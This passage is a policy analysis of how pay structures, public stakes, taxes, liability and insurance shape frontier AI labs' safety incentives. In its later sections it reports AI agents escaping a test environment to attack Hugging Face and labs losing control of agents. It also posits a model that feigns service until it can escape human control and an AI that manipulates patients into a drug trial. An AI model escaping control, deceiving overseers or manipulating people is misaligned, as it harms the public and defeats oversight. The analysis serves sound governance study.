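The drilling company Transocean was an extreme example of this problem. In 2010 its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people. The next year, it told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, judged by its usual statistics, and it paid executives part of their safety bonuses. Counts of minor injuries were a very poor guide to the chance of a blowout.

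A bonus for having few incidents also gives people a reason to hide them. A lab could instead reward staff for finding and fixing dangerous flaws, have someone outside the company check the work, and cancel the bonus if a flaw the staff knew about hurt somebody. Staff might still choose flaws that are easy to find, but the bonus would reward them for looking, which liability rules often fail to do.

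### Decision-makers with nothing at stake

A leader without a financial stake, such as one of Anthropic's trustees, gains no money from the test release and loses none by refusing it. A company may lose little protection by appointing leaders without shares. Bank chiefs with the largest exposure to their own share prices did worse in 2008, which casts doubt on the common belief that owning shares makes leaders careful.

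Critics usually object that leaders with no money at stake have no reason to try hard and may still want to win out of pride. But pride is no less of a problem in leaders who own shares, and outside evaluators with access to the models could make leaders without a stake less dependent on what staff tell them. A harder problem is that shareholders may be able to overrule these leaders, as they can at Anthropic.

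### A public stake

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) calculated the stake's value from OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were at a very early stage, OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes, and the deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

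A proportional stake leaves the shape of everyone else's payoff unchanged. If the existing owners would have received g(X) when the company is worth X, they now receive 0.95·g(X). In the original example, the value to them of a careful release falls from 100 to 95, and the average value of a hasty one falls from 95 to 90.25, so they still prefer care. The holder of an option with a strike of 100 still prefers haste, which now pays 38 on average instead of 40. In the test case, the owners still release the model, because they gain 2.85 instead of 3. Very cautious owners might become slightly bolder, because their possible gains and losses are now smaller.

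The stake would change the government's own incentives. Axios points out that it would give the government a vested interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its strongest models. The government arguably already has such an interest, since it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Shared equally, $42.6 billion is also only about $125 per American. But officials who manage a fund and want it to do well may care more about OpenAI's share price than tax collectors do.

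A public stake could also add convexity. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a lab has more reason to rescue it, and a lab that expects a rescue holds a free put option. A ban on using public money to support the lab would reduce this danger, but only if people believed that Congress would keep to it in a crisis.

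Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would go much further. In *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Nolan (2026) describes it as a compulsory transfer of 50% of the shares, with voting rights and board seats. Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders' office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay an annual dividend of $1,000 per person.

The fund's votes matter more than the percentage of shares it holds. In the test case, a fund with half the shares gains 1.5 while the citizens it represents lose 6, so a fund that counted both would vote against the release. A fund that owned half of every lab would also have no reason to favor one over another, and could slow them all at once. Its managers might instead vote for whatever raised next year's dividend. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Nolan that both plans left open who would sit on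 the fund's board and how the money would reach households.

### The windfall clause and profit caps

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of any profits large enough to make up a significant part of the world's economic output. It argues that companies could sign cheaply now, while such profits are unlikely, and would find it hard to back out later.

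Under the illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start once annual profits passed about $120 billion. A company with $3 trillion in profits would give away about $371 billion, or 12%.

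This makes the payoff concave only at the very top. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit. A cap on investors' returns, like the one OpenAI abandoned, has the same limitation when it is far above the company's present value. If owners could keep everything up to 1,000, the hasty release would still be worth 180 or 10 to them.

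A cap on owners' returns can discourage an extreme gamble even if it is far above the lab's current value. Suppose a lab worth 100 could try a project with a 2% chance of making it worth 10,000 and a 98% chance of ruining it. The project is worth 200 on average to owners without a cap, but only 20 to owners who can keep no more than 1,000. If some investors value AI companies mainly for a small chance of enormous profits, a cap or a windfall clause would change what they want those companies to do today.

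Who gets the money also matters. In the race example, the laggard took the shortcut unless the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was less than about 23. If the winner gives 39 of its prize of 100 to its rival, that is enough to prevent the shortcut. If it gives the money to the public instead, it has to give away 77, because the loser still gets nothing. Tan's argument that the windfall clause could calm a race therefore works best if the other labs are among the recipients, but it would be hard to persuade the public to accept that.

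A company could also avoid the clause by moving profits to another firm or spending them on growth, and rivals that hadn't signed could offer investors more. A compulsory clause would remove the rivals' advantage, and would amount to a tax.

### Taxes on success

Axios reports proposals to take a percentage of AI companies' pre-tax income or to tax every token, the small unit of text a model processes. A token tax rises with use, so it makes AI more expensive whether the product is harmless or dangerous. The effect of an income tax on risk depends on how the tax treats losses.

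*Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) showed that a tax can make investors take more risk. If the government takes a fixed share of gains and refunds the same share of losses, the tax reduces the variability of an investor's returns as well as their average. An investor who was comfortable with the original level of risk can then take a bigger gamble to restore it. If the government taxes gains but refunds none of the losses, the gamble becomes less attractive.

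Suppose the hasty release makes the lab worth 250 instead of 180 when it goes well. The table shows what remains after a 60% tax on any change from the lab's starting value of 100. The last column gives the average log satisfaction of the early employee with a strike of 5 and outside wealth of 10, who gets 4.65 from the careful release.

| Tax | Careful | Hasty, goes well | Hasty, goes badly | Hasty, on average | Employee's satisfaction from haste |
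|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 | 10 | 130 | 4.12 |
| 60% of gains, losses ignored | 100 | 160 | 10 | 85 | 3.91 |
| 60% of gains, 60% of losses refunded | 100 | 160 | 64 | 112 | 4.67 |

A shareholder who looks only at the average payoff chooses the hasty release if there is no tax or if the tax gives refunds for losses, but rejects it if the tax ignores losses. The cautious employee rejects it without a tax but narrowly accepts it with refunds, because the government would bear most of any loss.

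Gentry and Hubbard (2000), in *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry*, used American household data to study the opposite case, in which taxes make payoffs less convex. A progressive tax takes a larger share of a big success than it gives back after a failure, so they call it a success tax. People who faced more progressive rates were less likely to leave a job and work for themselves. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, although training a frontier model is very different from starting a small business.

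Real tax systems fall somewhere in between, and they treat AI companies differently from one another. An American company can set past losses against up to 80% of its later profits, which doesn't help a startup that fails before making any. Google can deduct its AI losses from its advertising profits in the same year, so the government shares the cost of its failures right away. A higher corporate tax rate might therefore discourage gambles at independent labs while making them easier to bear at Google.

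Without relief for losses, a tax would have to exceed 77%, the same threshold as for gifts to the public, to stop the laggard from taking the shortcut. With full relief, no rate below 100% would be enough, because the tax would shrink the loss from failure along with the prize. A success tax may also discourage labs from taking useful risks in research. Governments could exempt research spending, but labs would then have a reason to classify almost all their spending as research.

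### Which proposals protect outsiders

This section uses the test release to separate proposals that bear on external harm from those that mainly affect the share price or who receives the profits. It starts with the most direct proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on the test release | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Malus, clawback or a safety bonus that executives lose after harm | Blocks it if they would lose enough | The personal cost of harming outsiders |
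| Cash pay, or no stake, for those who decide | Removes the financial reason to approve it | Freedom to refuse |
| Public stake with a controlling vote | Blocks it if the fund counts harm to citizens | Who decides |
| Debt-like pay | None, because the lab stays solvent | The risk of bankruptcy |
| Windfall clause, profit cap or success tax | None | The reward for winning a race |
| Deferred shares without malus | None | When people can sell |
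| 5% public stake without votes | None | Who gets the profits |

The proposals would rank differently for other dangers. Debt-like pay would rank higher if the damage could bankrupt the lab. If labs cut corners mainly because they are racing, a smaller prize could protect outsiders more than any pay reform, although it would do so by slowing everyone down rather than by making any particular release less attractive.

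Malus is also much easier to apply to a hired manager than to a founder. At the price in Anthropic's last private funding round, each founder's shares were worth about $14 billion, so a release that added 3% to the company's value would make each founder $420 million richer. If the release had a one-in-ten chance of hurting outsiders, a founder who cared only about money would refuse it only if they stood to lose more than $4.2 billion when that happened. No bonus is that large, so for malus to deter the founders, they would have to agree to forfeit some of their shares.

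## Proposals to make AI developers bear more of the losses

A court judgment could deter even a founder with $14 billion in shares, because it lowers the value of the whole company. In the last example, the founders would oppose the release if the company had to pay more than 30% of its value whenever it hurt outsiders. Under current law, AI developers seldom face liability that large.

### What a developer would pay today

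In an ordinary American injury case, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was negligent and that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. The law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask this question narrowly. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects a developer that ran the standard tests to escape liability if a criminal then bypassed the model's safeguards to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

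A developer that follows common practice can still be found negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs carried none. The paper concludes that voluntary AI safety standards could already influence what a court considers reasonable. Software makers still disclaim all liability in their terms of use, which makes it harder for customers to recover losses. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago. The disclaimers don't bind strangers harmed by the software, because they never agreed to the terms.

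State governments have begun to sue as well. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after hundreds of the company's agents got out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

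The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's law on unfair business practices allows up to $2,500 per violation, according to the California Attorney General. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled ten million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion. California also wants a court order against unsafe testing, which could cost OpenAI more than a small penalty would.

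Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Altman holds almost no OpenAI shares, so a judgment against the company would have little effect on his wealth, but a judgment against him personally would reduce it.

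Laws written specifically for AI set fairly low maximum penalties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards. It caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has dropped a separate directive that would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

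Other state bills would have widened or narrowed liability. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 would have made developers pay for some injuries to people who were not using the model, however careful the developer had been. California's SB 813, from the same year, would have given developers a defense against injury claims if a private safety body had certified them. If certification required the precaution in the earlier example, this defense would work like a negligence rule, and a lab with enough to lose would take the precaution to get it. But a lab could skip the precaution and still owe nothing if certification required only paperwork.

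### What insurers cover, and how far the money goes

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered, because policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single error. A company with a limit of $5 million per claim could receive no more than that for one data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits.

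Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk, so he has a professional interest in the subject, although he states that the company did not fund his research. He estimates that the most liability cover any company can buy is about $20 billion.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses Hurricane Katrina and the Covid-19 pandemic's cost to the United States as comparisons.

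| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| SB 53's limit on penalties for a major incident | $1 million |
| Largest EU fine for a company with sales of $68 billion a year | About $2 billion |
| Most liability cover a company can buy | About $20 billion |
| Damage from Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion |
| Money available to Anthropic in September 2026 | $146.7 billion |
| Anthropic's value after its first day of trading | $1.76 trillion |
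| Cost of Covid-19 to the United States | $16 trillion |

Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment today, though in mid-2025 Trout thought a bill of that size could bankrupt many AI start-ups, possibly including Anthropic. Paying for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina would use up about 85% of the money Anthropic had available in September. A pandemic on the scale of Covid would cost about nine times what the company was worth.

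These figures qualify Trout's finding that the major developers are unlikely to be judgment-proof. He compared their resources with $20 billion, the most insurers could cover, but AI could do more harm than that. A lab worth $1.6 trillion could pay for only a tenth of a $16 trillion disaster, so the prospect would deter it as poorly as it did the lab in the precaution example, which had assets of 100 and refused to spend 5 to remove a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of harm.

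### Charging for near misses

Weil would first apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law already does to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. The lab with assets of 100 would still refuse the precaution.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens.

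Suppose an AI system has to recruit patients to test a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them fall ill. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. Under Weil's rule, the court would make the developer compensate the patients. It would also estimate the chance that the same fault would have caused a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, and add damages for that risk.

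In the precaution example, victims of the disaster could never collect 900 of the 1,000 they would be owed. The uncollectable part averages 18, which is 2% of 900. Suppose that the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss that does 1 of harm, and that the precaution would prevent both. The court would set

punitive damages = (2% × 900) / 20% = 90.

A near miss would then cost the lab 91, which it could pay. Skipping the precaution would cost the lab 20.2 on average, the same as it would cost society, so the lab would pay 5 for the precaution.

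| Near misses per disaster | Punitive damages needed | Most the lab can pay for a near miss | Lab's expected cost of skipping the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 100 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 180 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 4 |

Punitive damages work here because the lab's losses stop growing only when harm exceeds 100, so a larger bill for a near miss still adds to them. The lab takes the precaution if near misses are at least one and a half times as likely as the disaster. For its costs to match the full danger, near misses must be about nine times as likely as the disaster. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would also require labs to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. That would increase the largest bill a lab could pay, so punitive damages would work with fewer near misses.

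A lab might also suppress the warning signs. Suppose a filter costing 1 would stop the near misses but do nothing about the disaster. The lab would pay 1 for the filter and expect to lose another 2 in the disaster, for a total of 3, which is less than the real precaution costs. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies could respond this way. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. The near miss in this example would fail that test because the filter is the cheapest way to prevent it. The lab would then owe no punitive damages and have no reason to buy the filter, but it would still skip the precaution.

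American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the award in the example is 90 times the compensation. In 1993, however, the Court had allowed a jury to consider the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused. That ruling leaves some room for Weil's approach, but perhaps not enough for awards based on a kind of disaster that has never happened.

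The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of event Weil had in mind. If OpenAI has lost control of its agents 80 times without a catastrophe, near misses may be common for this type of danger. A court would still have to estimate how likely the same failures were to shut down a hospital network or a power grid, and the cost of repairing Hugging Face's computers would help very little with that estimate.

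### An insurer with a handful of customers

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to each buy at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, including those that ordinary policies exclude. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell this cover if the law requires much more than $500 million. So he wants legislators to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers don't form one.

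An insurer of this kind would deal only with catastrophic AI risk. It could not wait for claims to guide its prices, because the first claim might be enormous. Trout expects it to model disasters, borrow engineers from the labs and pay for safety research that no single lab would fund. He contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete for that business and, if the law let them, exclude catastrophes.

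Suppose the lab in the precaution example has to buy 200 of insurance cover on top of its own 100 in assets. An insurer that can see whether the lab takes the precaution charges nothing if it does and 4 (2% of 200) if it doesn't. Skipping the precaution then costs the lab 4 in premiums and an average of 2 from its own assets, for a total of 6. That is more than the precaution costs, so the lab takes it.

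A rich company could defeat the purpose of an insurance requirement by buying the policy from its own subsidiary, known as a pure captive. The premium would stay inside the company, and nobody outside would judge the risk. Trout would not let policies from captives meet the requirement, because he expects Google and Microsoft to use them otherwise.

$2 billion is about a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, so it adds almost nothing to what victims of a huge disaster could collect. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, but he hopes that an insurer would correct other problems, such as founders' optimism.

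A hypothetical lab has assets of 1,000, enough to pay for the whole disaster. Its founder believes the chance of disaster is 0.2%, but it is really 2%. The founder expects to lose only 2 by skipping the precaution, so they skip it. The law then requires the lab to insure 200 of the loss, and the insurer knows the true chance. Skipping the precaution now means paying a premium of 4, and the founder expects to lose another 1.6 from the uninsured 800. The founder still believes the chance is 0.2%, but takes the precaution to save 5.6.

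A mutual's owners would be the companies it is supposed to discipline, and they might use its safety conditions to keep out new competitors or vote for lenient inspections. Trout thinks that peer pressure and shared losses make mutuals better than other insurers at preventing harm, but he sees a danger in keeping the negligence rule. Under that rule, courts compare a company's care with that of the rest of its industry, so research that raised the industry's standard could make the insurer's other customers liable. The insurer would therefore help careless labs catch up but have little reason to make the best ones safer, which is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

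### Making rivals pay what is left

Friedman proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. The idea comes from the funds that American insurers must support to cover customers of failed insurers. Each lab's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose five labs have assets of 100 each, and one is about to make the release that might do 1,000 of harm. If the harm occurs, that lab pays its 100 and the other four pay 400 between them, so victims receive 500 instead of 100.

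The rule changes the incentives of the rival labs, each of which now also expects to lose 2 without the precaution. The lab making the release still saves only 2 by taking it, so its own incentive is unchanged. The precaution costs 5 and saves the five labs 10 in total, so they could all gain from a deal. The first lab would contribute up to 2, which leaves at least 3 for the others to pay. No rival would pay 3 to save 2, but two of them could split the cost, though each would prefer that others paid.

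Friedman suggests that labs could agree on common safety practices, admit outside auditors and share tools for controlling their models. A lab that keeps such a tool to itself would have a reason to give it away. Labs might worry that competition law forbids these agreements, so he suggests an explicit exemption. Labs would also have to show rivals some of their most valuable secrets, or trust an auditor to inspect them on the rivals' behalf.

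The formula for each lab's share could weaken the scheme if it were based only on size, as measured by computing power or revenue. A lab that spent heavily on safety would then owe as much for a rival's disaster as an equally large lab that spent nothing on safety.

Friedman also hopes to slow the race between labs, but Tan's model suggests this may be difficult. In the model, each lab decides whether to deploy first, and a loss that falls equally on the leader and the follower doesn't affect that decision. If a rival's disaster would bankrupt a lab anyway, the lab has less to lose by deploying first, and it has even more reason to hurry if it considers itself safer than its rival. Shared liability could still make all the labs more eager to agree to slow down together.

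The responsible lab would normally have to run out of money before the others paid anything. Friedman worries that this might destroy a lab close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy what was left of it. He therefore considers making the others pay sooner. But if they started to pay once the lab had lost 50, skipping the precaution would cost the lab only 1 on average. He suggests that the early payments could be loans to the lab.

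### The government as insurer

The government already tends to pay after a disaster that private insurers can't cover. Trout suggests it charge for this in advance. In the precaution example, the government would insure the 900 that the lab can't pay. It would charge 18 if the lab skipped the precaution and nothing if the lab took it. The precaution would then be worth 20 to the lab, the same as to society, because the lab also expects to lose 2 of its own money without it.

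The lab pays this premium before anything goes wrong, so the charge would deter it even if a disaster left no courts and nobody to compensate. Trout acknowledges that in that case the premium would be a tax on danger rather than insurance. The government could spend the money on safety research.

A lab worth $1.6 trillion with a 2% chance of doing $16 trillion of harm would pay a premium of $288 billion, more than four times Anthropic's current annual sales. At a 0.1% chance, the premium would be $14.4 billion, about a fifth of those sales. Whether a company stayed in business could therefore depend on the official estimate of the risk, and the company would lobby hard to lower it. In the precaution example, if officials put the chance at 0.2% instead of 2%, the premium would fall to 1.8 and the lab would skip the precaution.

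Governments have given in to such pressure before. The US National Flood Insurance Program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt. A flat charge is easier to collect, but Trout expects the weakest incentives from funds like the US oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel.

### Can anyone price the risk?

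Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could make AI much safer, because insurers have struggled with hacking. Cyber insurers learn too little about a customer's security from questionnaires, so they still base most premiums on the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improves its defenses may therefore save almost nothing on premiums. Insurers also lack good evidence about which defenses work best, and experts agree even less about how to make AI systems safe.

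A premium that ignores precautions can do harm as well as good. Suppose the release in the precaution example would earn the lab 15. The best outcome is for the lab to take the precaution and release, for a gain of 10. If the lab must buy full cover at a flat premium of 20, it abandons the release. That prevents a release without the precaution, which would have lost society 5 on average, but it also prevents the release with it. If the release would earn 30, the lab releases without the precaution and keeps 10, and society loses the 15 that the precaution would have saved.

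Trout replies that crude premiums are still useful, because competition probably makes labs release models too quickly and too widely. An insurer can also refuse to cover a lab that lacks a particular safeguard without calculating an exact price. He adds that a government agency would find the risks just as hard to assess, since most of the experts work for the labs.

The reply is stronger for Trout's own proposal than for AI insurance in general. Cyber insurers avoid thorough inspections because their customers could leave, but under Trout's proposal the labs would have only one insurer. Thorough inspections help only if the insurer knows what makes a lab safe, however. Insurers couldn't have required two-factor authentication before someone invented it, and the precautions that would prevent an AI catastrophe may not exist yet.

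### Proof, and reasons to hide it

Insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay. If victims of the 1,000 disaster could prove their case only one time in ten, the premium for full cover would be 2 instead of 20, and the lab would skip the precaution again. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Friedman acknowledges that his own proposal also depends on liability, since rivals owe nothing until a court has found the first lab liable.

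Proof could be difficult even when the harm is obvious. Schwarcz and Wolff describe an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model the attacker used. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives harder cases. Nobody could sue over an election that AI-written falsehoods helped to swing. Nor could anyone sue a lab for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up, even if the market leader then rushed out a dangerous model.

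The law could make some of these cases easier. Trout proposes holding the developer alone responsible for certain catastrophes, so victims would not have to work out how to divide the blame. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear plants, whose operators are liable for what intruders do if the plant's security was inadequate. A developer that failed to protect its model from thieves could be liable in the same way. Neither rule would help a victim who can't tell which model the attacker used.

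Heavier liability also gives companies more reason not to disclose incidents. Under Weil's rule, the near miss in the example costs the lab 91. If only one near miss in ten became public, the expected cost of skipping the precaution would fall from 20.2 to 3.8, and the lab would skip it. A court couldn't compensate with a larger award, because the lab has only 100. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI has refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

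Schwarcz and Wolff would therefore focus on requiring companies to report their risks and accidents. They argue that if the United States had required reports of hacking twenty years ago, insurers and regulators would now know much more about which defenses work. Their argument is a stronger case for reporting rules than against liability. A law could impose both liability and reporting requirements, and punish a hidden near miss more severely than a reported one. Reporting would also give courts and insurers some of the evidence they need to estimate risks.

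### When liability stops useful work

Weil argues that strict liability would not hold back AI that is worth having, because if a release does more good than harm, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm. He thinks liability would deter developers only when the danger starts to rival the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down.

This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a release is worth 30 to society but earns the lab only 15, because other companies copy its ideas and people who never pay for the model benefit from discoveries made with it. The release also has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of harm, and no precaution can reduce that risk. Society gains 10 on average. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose 5 and would cancel the release. A lab with only 100 to lose would expect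 to gain 13 and would go ahead, which is the better result for society. Subsidies for research with wide benefits could solve the problem without excusing labs from paying for harm. Weil supports prizes and public money for safety research, which labs tend to neglect because its benefits spread to everyone.

Compensation through the courts can also be an expensive way to insure people. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. If developers buy liability cover for the same injuries, customers pay for that too through higher prices, and strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. The objection applies mainly to common accidents and is weaker against Trout's proposal, which covers only catastrophes that existing policies mostly exclude.

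A strict law in one country might lead developers to move to another. They would still be liable for injuring people in the country they left, but its courts might struggle to collect damages if they kept few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

### Harm that no payment could cover

Punitive damages can't deter a disaster that gives no warning. Weil himself describes a model that appears to serve its users until it can escape human control. Such a model would cause no near misses for a court to punish. If warnings were rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

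Private insurance and shared liability have a different limit, which is how much the insurers or labs can pay. The five labs in Friedman's example could pay 500 between them, so a disaster of 10,000 would cost them no more than one of 1,000. Trout considers human extinction uninsurable, but he expects that work to prevent smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That seems plausible for some dangers, since better control of AI agents could prevent both the hacking of a company and something much worse. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only in models far more capable than any a lab has tested.

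A premium paid to the government would still apply to these disasters, but someone would have to price them. An approval rule avoids part of that difficulty because the regulator can refuse a release until the lab takes the precaution, even if the lab couldn't pay for the damage or nobody would survive to sue. The regulator still has to judge, as an insurer would, whether the precaution is worth its cost. If it judges wrongly, it may block a useful model or approve a deadly one.

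Some legal scholars see liability as a stopgap until regulators are ready. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. He also thinks developers know much more than regulators about their own models and would use that knowledge if they had to pay for mistakes. This is a good argument for harms that a victim could prove and a lab could pay for, but a lab that expects never to pay has no financial reason to use what it knows.

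Approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Guerreiro and colleagues propose mandatory testing on the assumption that a small test can do only a little damage, but OpenAI's tests reached another company's computers. A regulator would therefore need some control over dangerous experiments as well as finished products. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during such experiments. If so, a regulator that examined only the public version would see a safer model than the one running in the lab.
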